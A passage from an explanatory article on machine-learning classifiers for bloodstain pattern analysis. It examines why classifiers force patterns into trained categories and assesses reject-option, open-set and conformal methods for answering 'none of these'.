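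Li and Shen suggest several possible causes, including lighting, cameras and the way the patterns were made. Resolution alone could explain much of the problem. The two images from Arthur and colleagues had about 6.4 pixels per millimetre, compared with nearly 24 in the public scans. A stain 0.3 mm across would span seven pixels in the public scans but only two in the other images, too few to fit a meaningful ellipse. The program also measures area in pixels. Unless someone rescaled the images, which Li and Shen do not mention doing, each stain's measured area would have been about 14 times smaller than in the public scans, and the classifier had learned to associate small stains with gunshots.

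The abstract of the journal version is more restrained than the earlier one. Li and Shen now suggest that the model has potential "in similar scenarios", which seems about right.

### Learning from the image itself

A convolutional neural network learns which features to use from the training images. It slides small filters across each image, and training adjusts the filters until their outputs separate the categories. An early example was trained on two categories, drip stains and spatter stains, and correctly classified 365 of 366 test images, each showing a single dried stain. Its developers noted that it still had trouble with wet blood, apparently because of reflections on the surface. *A first step towards a machine learning-based framework for bloodstain classification* (Jung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) reported 80% accuracy using machine learning and deep learning on three categories: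 swing, impact and cessation, the last of which means blood thrown off an object that stops abruptly. The classification system it used has 14 types of bloodstain, so 11 types had no category.

In *A preliminary investigation into the classification of wipe and swipe bloodstain patterns*, Griffiths and Parker (2025) trained Microsoft's Azure Custom Vision, a commercial product that learns to sort whatever labelled images a customer supplies. They used 5,425 images in five categories: impact, expirated, cessation cast-off, wipe and swipe. A swipe is the mark a bloody object leaves as it moves across a clean surface, and a wipe is the mark left when an object moves through blood that is already there. The program correctly classified all 40 test images, 20 of wipes and 20 of swipes. Fifty people who classified the same images averaged 52% correct, with 47% for wipes and 57% for swipes.

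Those people did about as well as someone guessing between the two words, so they are a weak comparison. The analysts in the 2017 study that Dror cites did considerably better, getting 32% wrong. The program's perfect score is also less precise than it looks, because a program with a true error rate of 7% would still get all 40 images right about one time in twenty. After further training, its accuracy on rotated images was 98.75%. This is still the best result any of these classifiers has achieved on a distinction that people find difficult. But it applies only to wipes and swipes, because the test contained no patterns from the other three trained categories or from outside the five.

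Neural networks are sometimes less accurate. In *Explainable deep learning in bloodstain pattern analysis*, Pasalidi Chantzi, Millington and colleagues (2026) trained one to separate "impact" from "non-impact" patterns. The impact category combined 61 patterns from blows and 32 from gunshots, all taken from the public data sets. The non-impact category had 35 patterns that the researchers made with horse blood, 17 of them satellite spatter from dripping and 18 from a pump that imitates a severed artery. Over ten rounds of training and testing, accuracy averaged 67.3%, with a best result of 79%.

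In Pasalidi Chantzi and colleagues' study, 14 of the 19 test images in each round were impact patterns, so a program that always answered "impact" would have scored 74%. The researchers call their results promising, but judging by the figures for each round, the network correctly classified impact patterns about 113 times out of 140 and other patterns only 15 times out of 50. Most of the non-impact images it misclassified were satellite spatter, which human analysts also tend to mistake for impact. Low resolution was probably a problem here too, because the researchers shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels. On the largest boards, one pixel covered about five millimetres, more than the width of most of the stains.

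The network did badly even though its images contained clues that no crime scene would provide. Nearly all the impact images were flatbed scans, and the non-impact ones were mobile phone photographs. Some of the gunshot scans also had visible gaps where boards had been joined, which Pasalidi Chantzi and colleagues acknowledge an algorithm could detect. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer, to check what the network was responding to. In at least one image that the network correctly classified as impact, the map was dark over the stains and bright around them.

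### New conditions and new mechanisms

Every test pattern in these studies came from one of the trained categories. Several studies did vary the conditions, with mixed results.

| Study | Trained categories | Accuracy in the main test | Change of conditions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur and colleagues | Impact, cast-off | 98% | Paint and wallpaper (this was the main test) |
| Liu and colleagues | Gunshot, blunt impact | 99% at 30 cm, 86% at 120 cm | Muzzle gases: lower accuracy |
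| Li and Shen | Gunshot, blunt impact | 92.9% | Other laboratories' images: about 50% |
| Jung and colleagues | Swing, cessation, impact | 80% | None reported |
| Griffiths and Parker | Impact, expirated, cessation cast-off, wipe, swipe | 100% (wipes and swipes only) | Rotated images: 98.75% |
| Pasalidi Chantzi and colleagues | Impact (blows and gunshots), non-impact (satellite spatter and arterial patterns) | 67.3% | None reported |

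A classifier can misclassify a pattern made under new conditions even when it was trained on the mechanism that produced it. Researchers can measure how often this happens and try to fix it by training the classifier on more varied examples of the same mechanisms. For example, they can help a gunshot classifier cope with muzzle gases by removing the plate and firing more shots. This remedy doesn't work for a mechanism the classifier was never trained on, because the correct answer isn't one of its options. More data on gunshots and blows would not allow the classifier by Liu and colleagues to answer "cough".

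Even with extra data, Li and Shen's program might discard the evidence that a cough produced the pattern. The air bubbles that help analysts recognise expirated blood can leave ring-shaped stains, and the program removes stains with holes before it computes the features. That is a reasonable way to remove overlapping stains when separating gunshots from blows, but on an expirated pattern it could remove the most useful stains and pass the rest to a classifier that can only classify them as a gunshot or a blow.

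## Why does a classifier put every pattern into a trained category?

Zou and Stern object to forcing every pattern into a trained category because one generally cannot be certain that the pattern came from one of only two mechanisms. All the classifiers described so far force this choice because of arithmetic they share.

### From scores to a category

A classifier with K trained categories computes K scores for a new pattern and names the category with the highest score. Ties aside, one score is always the highest, so the classifier always names a category. It compares the scores only with one another, so if gunshot scores −3,000 and impact −3,001, the answer is gunshot, just as it would be for scores of 3 and 2. In the quadratic discriminant that Arthur and colleagues used, two very low scores mean that the pattern is far from the average of both categories, but the classifier still names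 the one with the higher score.

Many classifiers also report a probability for each category. A discriminant, which models how the features vary within each category, gets these probabilities from Bayes' rule:

P(k | x) = πₖ fₖ(x) ÷ Σⱼ πⱼ fⱼ(x).

Here x is the list of features, fₖ(x) is the probability density of those features among patterns of category k, and πₖ is the prior probability of that category. The sum runs over the K trained categories. Neural networks usually convert their scores s into probabilities with a function called softmax, which has the same form:

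P(k | x) = exp(sₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Dividing by the sum makes the K probabilities add up to one for any input. The full form of Bayes' rule divides by the overall probability of the findings, which includes every mechanism that could have produced them. The classifier's sum includes only the trained categories, so its probabilities are correct only if nothing else is possible. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on image recognition, states this condition by writing the output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), the probability of category y given the image x and given that the true category is on the known list C. Software normally displays the number without the condition.

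A classifier treats a pattern's features as coordinates and divides the whole space of possible values among its K categories. A linear discriminant separates two categories with a straight boundary, and a quadratic one uses a curved boundary. A decision tree cuts the space into boxes, and the outermost boxes extend without limit. If the last question in a tree is whether the mean stain area is above 1 mm², a pattern that reaches it with a mean of 50 mm² ends up in the same box as one with a mean of 1.1 mm². Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, each of which puts every possible pattern into some box.

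### A cough with one feature

An invented example shows what this does to the probabilities. Suppose a classifier uses a single standardised feature, z. Among gunshot patterns z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and among impact patterns it follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The two categories have equal priors. The densities are then proportional to exp(−z²/2) for gunshot and exp(−(z − 3)²/2) for impact, and the logarithm of the odds on impact is

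z²/2 − (z − 3)²/2 = 3z − 4.5.

The border, where the odds are even, is at z = 1.5. Now someone coughs blood onto a wall, and the pattern has z = 8. The log odds are 19.5, so the odds on impact are about 294 million to one. (With equal priors, that is also the likelihood ratio.)

| z | Standard deviations from gunshot mean | Standard deviations from impact mean | Classifier's probability of impact |
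|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.011 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.989 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 0.999999997 |

The classifier's confidence measures how far a pattern lies from the border between the two categories, not how much it resembles others in its category. Only about one impact pattern in 3.5 million would have a z of 8 or more, yet the classifier gives the cough a higher probability of being an impact pattern than it gives an average impact pattern at z = 3. At z = 1.5 it gives the two categories equal probability, although such a pattern would be unremarkable for either mechanism, because about 13% of gunshot patterns and 13% of impact patterns lie at least that far from their own mean.

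The classifier's label for the cough can also depend on facts unrelated to coughs. Suppose gunshot patterns were more varied, with a standard deviation of 2, and everything else stayed the same. At z = 8 the cough would then be four standard deviations from the gunshot mean and five from the impact mean, and the classifier would assign a 98% probability to gunshot. An investigator who saw only the output could not tell that the result depended on how much gunshot patterns vary.

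### Three constraints that are easy to confuse

Complaints about forced choice may refer to any of three constraints on a classifier. It has to give an answer, it treats its list of categories as complete, and its probabilities have to add up to one over that list. Removing one of these constraints does not remove the others.

The simplest way to remove the obligation to answer is to let the program abstain whenever its highest probability is below some level, say 95%. In the example, it would abstain for any z between about 0.52 and 2.48. That range contains about 30% of real gunshots and 30% of real blows, but not the cough, which the program would still call an impact pattern. The rule doesn't prevent this error because it relies on a probability calculated as if the list of categories were complete. Some other rules, which check a pattern against each category separately, can do better.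 In the test by Ristenpart and colleagues, the analysts who misnamed the flicked blood were also free to abstain.

Dropping the rule that the probabilities add up to one is not enough either. A program that scores each category separately from 0 to 1 could give them all low scores, but whether it does depends on how it was trained. If it learned to recognize impact patterns only by contrast with gunshots, its impact score at z = 8 would still be close to 1. Separate prompts for each category did not stop analysts in the test by Hicklin and colleagues from classifying coughed blood as impact.

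The assumption that the list of categories is complete is called the closed-set assumption in machine learning. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the assumption that the training and test data contain a fixed set of classes and that no others exist. When a program is trained on cats and dogs, the implicit assumption is that there are no other classes. People usually make this assumption without deciding to, by using training examples that all carry one of K labels.

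Those examples also determine which features the program learns. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a classifier encourages it to learn only the features that separate its categories. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart. A standard measure of how unusual those features were ranked a random dog above a random picture from the trained categories only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on gunshots and blows likewise does little to make a program learn what air bubbles look like in a stain. If the features don't capture the information that would reveal a cough, adjusting the final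 probabilities can't recover it.

### Confidence far from the training data

Confidence can also grow in neural networks as it does in the one-feature example. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies this effect in networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every category's score is a linear function of the input. If someone multiplies all of an input's values by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually stays in a single region. Apart from rare exceptions, one category's score then rises faster than the others, so the gap keeps widening and the softmax probability of that category approaches 1. The term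 3z has the same effect in the example.

Hein and colleagues tested this with images of random noise. The median factor by which pixel values had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three other networks. Images scaled this way usually have pixel values beyond the permitted range, so the theorem does not directly cover ordinary pictures. But when the researchers brought the values back into range, all four networks still gave at least 98.7% of the noise images a confidence above 95%. The results for real pictures were less extreme. The digit network averaged 82% confidence on handwritten letters, compared with 99% on digits.

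They also proved that for another type of network, which bases its scores on distance from the training examples, the probabilities for K categories each approach 1/K far from the data. So forcing probabilities to add up to one does not by itself produce false confidence. But for a classifier of gunshots and blows, 1/K is 50%, which is also the output for a pattern halfway between the two. A user could not tell from the number whether the pattern resembled both mechanisms or neither.

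Later work found this problem less severe in large networks that take in whole images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, noted that confidence works moderately well as a warning sign. Across a range of data sets and networks, an image from outside the training data received lower confidence than one from inside it 75% to 99% of the time. They attribute this to deep networks filtering out everything except the features that distinguish their categories, so an unfamiliar image tends to produce a weak signal and a less confident answer. They warn that examples with very few dimensions give a misleading impression of deep networks. This warning applies to the example of the cough at z = 8, but such examples are a better guide to the many bloodstain classifiers that use a short list of measured features.

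Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar tendency on eight data sets. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions often moved towards the answer they would give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each category a probability matching its share of the training data. There were exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network. The tests mostly used unusual versions of things the networks already knew, such as rotated digits and sketches of familiar objects, which are closer to a gunshot pattern on wallpaper than to a bloodstain pattern from a cough.

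A mechanism missing from the training data can also produce a pattern that looks ordinary. Pearce and colleagues attributed the failure of confidence as a warning more to outside images that the network represents much like trained ones than to inputs far from the training data. Coughed blood is likely to cause this problem for a bloodstain classifier because it can look very similar to an impact pattern. If the cough in the example had produced z = 3 instead of 8, that feature would not have shown that the pattern came from an untrained mechanism.

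Better networks do not necessarily help with such lookalikes. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, compared an older and a newer image network on pictures of aircraft, after leaving half of the aircraft types out of the training data. Both systems could reject a picture if their confidence was too low. The newer network accepted and correctly named 50% of the pictures of trained types, compared with 10% for the older one. But among pictures of untrained types that received at least 90% confidence, it also wrongly accepted 87%, compared with 48% for the older one.

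### Why reported accuracy hides the problem

An ordinary accuracy figure reveals little about how a classifier handles images from outside its trained categories. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on some of the categories in three image collections and held back the rest. The classifiers were 96% to 98% accurate on the trained categories. The held-back categories included other organisms and objects such as air bubbles and fibres. Depending on the collection, the classifiers put 28% to 50% of these images into a trained category with at least 90% confidence.

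The errors were also concentrated, with items from each missing category going mostly into one or a few trained ones. In one collection, the classifier put most bivalves in with the gastropods, so a sample full of mussels would look like a sample full of snails. If bloodstain classifiers behave the same way, most cough patterns will get the same wrong label instead of splitting evenly between "gunshot" and "impact". Running the program on several cough patterns from one scene could then produce matching errors that look like confirmation.

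The tests of bloodstain classifiers included no such outsiders, and neither did the test that Zou and Stern ran on their likelihood-ratio model. Let A be the accuracy in a test of this kind, and let q be the fraction of casework patterns with an untrained cause. The classifier gets all of those wrong. If it does no better on the remaining patterns than it did in the test, then

accuracy in casework ≤ (1 − q) × A.

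Li and Shen's boosted trees had an accuracy of about 93%. At that accuracy, the bound is 88% for q = 0.05, 74% for q = 0.2, and 47% for q = 0.5. At q = 0.2, missing mechanisms would account for more than three quarters of the errors, and even a classifier that never confused a gunshot with a blow could not exceed 80% accuracy. No one can estimate q from the published tests, because it was zero in all of them. Its value would also depend on how investigators chose the patterns. A laboratory that ran the program only after an analyst had ruled out other mechanisms would have a smaller q than one that ran it on every pattern.

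An overall accuracy figure can understate how often one answer is wrong. Suppose a program with 93% accuracy on each of its two trained categories, gunshot and impact, receives 40 gunshot patterns, 40 impact patterns and 20 cough patterns, and labels every cough pattern "impact". It will label 40 patterns "gunshot", and about 37 of those labels (93%) will be correct. It will label 60 patterns "impact", but only about 37 of those (62%) will be correct. A court given the "impact" label would therefore have much weaker evidence than the published accuracy suggests.

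A classifier can be tested on untrained categories if someone has collected examples of them. The official test set of a 2019 competition on skin lesions contains 8,238 images, about a quarter of which belong to an "unknown" category absent from the training data. In *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026) report that they removed those images before testing, leaving 6,191, because their system could choose only among eight diagnoses. Its balanced accuracy, the average across the eight categories of the share of images classified correctly, was 0.65. Counting "unknown" as a ninth category, which the system would always get wrong, would have lowered this to about 0.58. The bloodstain studies had no such images, so a reader cannot make even this rough correction.

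### When a short list is justified

A closed list is still appropriate in some cases. Zou and Stern accept that one can sometimes be confident that a pattern came from one of two mechanisms. Suppose a victim has been beaten with a bat, the pathologist finds no gunshot wound and no blood in the airways, and the investigators want to know whether the stains on a wall came from the blows or from the swing of the bat. These circumstances largely narrow the list to impact and cast-off. A probability that assumes one of those two is then close to what the investigators need, and a classifier built for that pair can concentrate on the features that separate them. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, it is considerably harder for a program to recognise unknown categories as well, partly because there is no limit to what those categories might be.

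Even here, the wall might have stains from both the blows and the swing, and a classifier trained on pure examples has no category for a mixture. The justification for the list of categories also has to come from the case. Researchers usually base the list on which patterns somebody has already made and scanned. Zou and Stern say that they chose gunshot and impact because data on those two were available. That is a good reason for a demonstration, but it doesn't help an investigator determine what could have happened in a particular room. Agreement between the two sides at a trial narrows what the court has to decide, but both sides can be wrong about the mechanism.

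How sure one has to be that the list of categories is complete depends on the pattern. The example with the invented feature z can be extended to include coughs, with a mean z of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. Before anyone examines the stains, a cough has a probability of 1%, and gunshot and impact share the other 99% equally. For a pattern at z = 3, including coughs barely changes the probability of impact, which stays at 0.989. At z = 8, including them lowers it from 0.999999997 to about 0.0002. Being 99% sure that the list was complete was therefore not enough for the pattern at z = 8, although the two-category classifier gave impact a higher probability there than at z = 3.

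## Can a classifier be built to answer "none of these"?

Several methods let a classifier reject a pattern instead of assigning it to a trained category. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to more than one category, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. In the one-feature example, where gunshot patterns average z = 0 and impact patterns average z = 3, a pattern at z = 1.5 is ambiguous and the cough at z = 8 is novel. Some methods detect only one of these problems, and none would normally reject a cough at z = 3, because it has the same value as an average impact pattern.

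### Abstaining when the top probability is low

The oldest method is the reject option that Chow analysed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs some smaller amount, c. If the top category has probability p, naming it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is therefore cheaper whenever

p < 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for abstaining, c, is 0.2, compared with 1 for an error. The program then names a category only if that category's probability is above 80%. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of abstentions, provided the probabilities are correct. They are incorrect when the true mechanism is missing from the list.

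The program therefore abstains at z = 1.5 but still classifies the pattern as impact at z = 8, where the expected loss is about three billionths. Lowering c enough to make it abstain at z = 8 would also make it abstain everywhere between z = −5 and z = 8. It would then classify only about 3 in 10 million real gunshots and blows.

### An "other" category

Another approach is to add an "other" category and train it on whatever other patterns are available. If the extra examples were coughs with a mean z of 8, the classifier would assign the cough to "other" with near certainty. If they were drips with a mean of −4 and the same spread as the existing categories, the cough would be twelve standard deviations from "other" and five from impact, so the classifier would still assign it to impact. The new category doesn't help in either case with the pattern at z = 1.5, which remains evenly split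 between gunshot and impact.

An "other" category may miss things that don't resemble its training examples, as Li and colleagues showed with photographs. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they resemble cups, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The "non-impact" category that Pasalidi Chantzi and colleagues used for bloodstains has the same limitation, because it contained only satellite spatter and simulated arterial patterns. Bendale and Boult (2016) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that nobody can train a program on every possible unknown.

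A related technique, outlier exposure, keeps the original categories but trains the network to give them equal probabilities on examples that belong to none of them. When Li and colleagues tried it, the network became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects fell by more than ten percentage points. A similar drop would be a serious drawback for bloodstain classifiers, which already seem to perform poorly on images from other laboratories.

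### Checking the fit to each category

A goodness-of-fit check compares the pattern with one category at a time. In a version that Guan and Tibshirani (2019) describe in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, the program rejects a category if the pattern's density under it is among the lowest 5% for genuine members. If it rejects every category, it makes no prediction. With one normally distributed feature, it rejects a category when the pattern's value is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the category's mean.

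The check gives sensible results for both patterns. At z = 8, the nearest mean is impact's, five standard deviations away. Only about 6 in 10 million impact patterns would be that far from the mean in either direction, so the check rejects impact. It also rejects gunshot. At z = 1.5, it rejects neither category, so the answer is "gunshot or impact".

A 5% cut-off also rejects 5% of genuine patterns from their own category. Half of the rejected gunshot patterns lie on the side towards impact and pass the check for impact, so they are wrongly labelled as impact instead of "none". A lower cut-off reduces both errors, but it makes the answers vaguer and allows more coughs to pass as one of the trained categories. The table assumes, as before, that coughs have a mean z of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.

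| Cut-off | Gunshots labelled "none" | Gunshots labelled "impact" only | Gunshots labelled "gunshot or impact" | Coughs accepted as impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 61% | 4% |

An answer of "none" can also be weak evidence that a mechanism outside the trained categories made the pattern. If 1% of patterns are coughs, then out of 10,000 patterns the 5% cut-off gives "none" for about 100 coughs and 248 gunshots and blows, so only 29% of the "none" answers are coughs. With the 0.1% cut-off, about 95% are.

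The check can't do better than this because it has no model of what else might have happened. Consider a pattern at z = −3. It is three standard deviations from the gunshot mean, so the 5% cut-off rejects it, but it is eleven standard deviations from the cough mean, so a cough is a far worse explanation. Li and colleagues make the general point with Bayes' rule. The probability that x comes from outside the known categories depends on the ratio

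p(x | outside) ÷ p(x),

where p(x) is the density of x among familiar inputs. A low p(x) does not by itself make this ratio high. Working out the ratio would require a model of "some other mechanism".

Using many features creates a further difficulty, because ordinary variation in most of them can largely mask an extreme value in one. The usual extension measures D², the squared distance from the category's average that also appears in the quadratic discriminant's score. Suppose a program uses 48 independent, normally distributed features, and the cough is five standard deviations from the impact mean on one of them but ordinary on the other 47. D² will then be about 25 + 47 = 72. About 1.4% of genuine impact patterns have a D² at least that large, compared with 6 in 10 million when the program used only the informative feature.

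In image networks, Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most informative directions improved detection of images outside the trained categories by more than ten percentage points on average. But they had to use those outside images to find the directions, and the best directions for one set of outside images made detection worse on others. Similarly, a feature that counts bubble rings might help detect bloodstains from a cough but be useless for detecting transfer stains.

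Goodness-of-fit checks also make poor classifiers on their own. In an example by Guan and Tibshirani, one of ten features separates two categories well, but the check returns both categories for a large share of the points because it never compares the categories with each other. A sensible approach would use the check to reject patterns that fit no category and an ordinary classifier to choose among the categories that remain.

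### Limiting how far a category extends

In computer vision, open-set recognition is the task of naming known categories while rejecting unknown ones. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, defined it in terms of the region of feature space that a program assigns to a category. In the one-feature example, the region for impact runs from z = 1.5 upwards without limit, and most of it is far from any training pattern. Scheirer and colleagues call the danger of labelling such empty regions open space risk. It can be measured as the fraction of the labelled region's volume that lies far from the training examples. Their method balances this risk against errors on the training data and adds a second boundary parallel to the first. If that boundary were at z = 5, the program would label patterns as impact only between 1.5 and 5 and would reject the cough.

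They also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training categories ÷ (test categories + target categories)).

The target categories are the ones the program is supposed to name. A classifier tested only on its trained categories, as the published bloodstain classifiers were, has an openness of 0. For a classifier trained on gunshots and blows, adding one mechanism it wasn't trained on to the test raises openness to 11%, and adding eight raises it to 42%.

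Bendale and Boult adapted the idea to neural networks with a method called OpenMax. For each category, they averaged the network's final scores over the training images it classified correctly. They fitted a statistical curve to the largest distances between those images' scores and the average, to estimate how unusual a given distance is. When a new image's scores are far from the average for one of its top categories, OpenMax lowers that category's score and transfers the difference to an extra category, "unknown". It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold. In the one-feature example, the distance rule should reject the cough at z = 8, and the probability threshold should reject the pattern at z = 1.5.

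The test set contained 50,000 images from 1,000 trained categories, 15,000 from other categories and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool the network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a simple threshold on the top probability, a gain of about four percentage points. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax may fail to reject an unfamiliar shark because its scores are too close to those of a known shark.

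### How well rejection works on lookalikes

Much of the later work is called out-of-distribution detection. A typical detector uses a trained network to score how familiar each new image is, based on the network's confidence, distances between features, or both. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of images from the trained categories, then count how many images from outside those categories it also accepts.

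Recent results are discouraging for categories that resemble the trained ones. *TriScore* (2026) reports four standard tests that included categories absent from training. Averaged over the four, its own detector and two strong competitors each accepted 48% to 50% of the images from those categories. The tests varied widely in difficulty, with a simple confidence threshold accepting 12% of unfamiliar handwritten digits but 55% to 70% of unfamiliar objects in the three photographic tests.

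Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet-1k, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They collected 655 images that belong in none of the categories, including one of a Denison barb, a fish that the original annotators had labelled as an electric ray. They then tried 21 detectors on each of eight networks trained on the 1,000 categories. The best combination still accepted 64% of the images as belonging to one of the categories. Even when other kinds of model were included, no combination accepted fewer than 51%. These images had already misled people, which makes them a reasonable analogue of the coughed blood that some analysts classified as impact.

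Changing the decision rule may help somewhat. Chen and colleagues, who found that newer networks made more confident mistakes in tests on aircraft types, propose checking whether there is enough evidence for the specific category the network predicted, instead of applying one threshold to a general score. Their rule substantially reduced confident false acceptances on birds, aircraft and a difficult part of ImageNet, while rejecting a similar share of known images.

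Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about the whole approach. Detectors based on confidence measure how uncertain the network's choice of label is, and detectors based on features measure how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures whether the input belongs to a new category. To find out how much a better rule could achieve, they trained a classifier on the network's features for images from both familiar and new categories, which gave it information a real detector would lack. It still couldn't separate the two groups completely on the harder tests, and using a larger network reduced the remaining error only slowly. This is a strong argument against relying on a rejection rule added at the end.

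### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error guarantees to almost any classifier, returns a set of categories instead of a single one. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, interpret an empty set as a novelty rejection and a set containing both of two categories as an ambiguity rejection. The version most suitable here sets aside some patterns of each category for calibration. It gives every pattern a score for how unusual it is for that category and computes

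p = (1 + number of calibration patterns at least as unusual as the new one) ÷ (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration patterns in the category. The set contains every category whose p-value is above a chosen level, say 5%.

With 50 calibration patterns per category, the pattern at z = 1.5 would have a p-value of about 0.15 for both gunshot and impact, so the program would return both. At z = 8, the cough would almost certainly be more unusual than all 50 patterns in each category, so both p-values would be 1/51, or about 0.02, and the program would return an empty set.

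The smallest possible p-value is 1/51, so the method cannot distinguish the cough from a pattern only slightly odder than the oddest calibration pattern. At a 1% significance level, it would never reject either category and would always return both. A p-value as low as 1 in 1,000 would require at least 999 calibration patterns per category. Zou and Stern had 59 usable impact patterns and 52 gunshot patterns. If half the gunshot patterns went to training, the smallest possible p-value for gunshot would be 1/27, or about 0.04.

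Pooling the categories for calibration would provide more patterns, but the guarantee would then hold only on average over the laboratory's mix of gunshots and blows, and casework may have a different mix. Calibrating each category separately avoids this problem, but *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) notes that smaller calibration sets can make the answers less specific.

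With separate calibration at the 5% level, the set is guaranteed to include "gunshot" for at least 95% of new gunshot patterns, and likewise for impact. This holds even if the features aren't normally distributed or the classifier is poor, as long as the new patterns are exchangeable with the calibration patterns of their category, which roughly means that they come from the same process, in no special order. A pattern from a gunshot through clothing onto a carpet would not meet this condition if all the calibration patterns were on poster board.

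Nor does the guarantee mean that an answer naming one category is right 95% of the time. An empty set is always an error for a pattern from a trained category, and a set with both categories is always correct. The single-category answers must account for all the remaining errors, so their error rate is

(total error rate − proportion of empty sets) ÷ proportion of single-category answers.

For the 5% cut-off in the example, this is (5% − 2.5%) ÷ 85%, or about 3%. The calculation assumes that there are no coughs. The guarantee covers only trained categories, so if there are coughs, it doesn't limit how many of them the program labels "impact".

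*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) works out how much unseen categories can weaken the overall guarantee. Suppose a method's sets should include the true category 90% of the time, but 20% of new cases belong to categories absent from the data. The sets can contain only known categories, so they will include the true one at most 80% of the time, and possibly as little as 70%. The paper's remedy is to add a "joker", a symbol for all unseen categories, to the set whenever a separate test cannot rule out a new category.

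The simplest version of that test ignores the features and uses only the labels. If M₁ categories have appeared exactly once among n cases, the p-value for the next case belonging to a new category is (M₁ + 1) ÷ (n + 1). The reasoning comes from a classical method for estimating how many species a survey has missed. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that the survey missed.

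This formula gives (0 + 1) ÷ 112, or about 0.009, for Zou and Stern's 111 patterns. That is below the 5% threshold for ruling out a new mechanism, but the result can't be applied to casework because the experimenters chose to make only gunshots and blows, which excluded rare mechanisms. The method of Xie and colleagues would need a representative sample of patterns with known causes, which casework seldom provides.

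Guan and Tibshirani's method needs no labels on the new cases. It trains a classifier to separate each known category from a batch of unlabelled new inputs, and it rejects an input that is much more typical of the batch than of any known category. A forensic laboratory could in principle use its case photographs as the batch. But case photographs differ from laboratory scans in lighting, surface and resolution as well as in mechanism, so the method might reject genuine gunshot patterns because they came from casework.

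### Finding groups without labels

Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without category labels, so it doesn't have to assign each pattern to a category chosen beforehand. Pachong and colleagues used it on their 398 drip patterns, which they made by letting one to ten drops fall from heights of 25 to 100 cm. When they left the height and the number of drops out of the model, the most important features were the circularity of the stains (60%), their mean intensity (28%) and the area of the parent stain (28%). These percentages measure each feature's influence on the model's output and do not add up to 100.

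All 398 patterns were made by dripping, so any groups among them must reflect something other than mechanism, such as the height of the fall or how many drops landed in the same place. This was a reasonable starting point for Pachong and colleagues, who wanted to identify useful features, but it shows why a group does not necessarily correspond to a mechanism. Patterns from one mechanism can form several groups, and a single group can include patterns from different mechanisms if the stains look similar. A program might detect that some patterns at a scene form a cluster unlike anything in its training data, but someone would still have to know how at least some similar patterns arose before calling that cluster "expirated".

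### Leaving a mechanism out on purpose

No published bloodstain study seems to have tested any of these methods on a mechanism left out of training. A basic test would need few new experiments. Researchers could combine the public gunshot and impact patterns with cast-off patterns like those Arthur and colleagues used, and with the 635 drip patterns that Kannan, Pachong and colleagues (2025) describe in *A dataset of drip patterns for teaching and research purposes*. They would train a classifier on three of the four mechanisms, set its rejection threshold using other patterns from those three, and then test it on the fourth. They would do this four times, leaving out a different mechanism each time.

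The results should include the share of left-out patterns the program accepts, the category it puts them in, and the share of patterns from the trained categories it rejects. The test would probably be easiest with drips left out, because large round stains look little like spatter. Leaving out gunshots would make it harder, given how often analysts confuse gunshots with blows. Coughs would still be worth adding, since they are absent from these four sets and are the more troublesome case.

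The main danger is that the program would distinguish patterns by laboratory instead of by mechanism. Kannan and colleagues made their drip patterns with cow's blood on surfaces that included grass and ceramic tile, whereas the gunshot and impact patterns are pig's blood, mostly on poster board. A program could reject every drip pattern because of its background.

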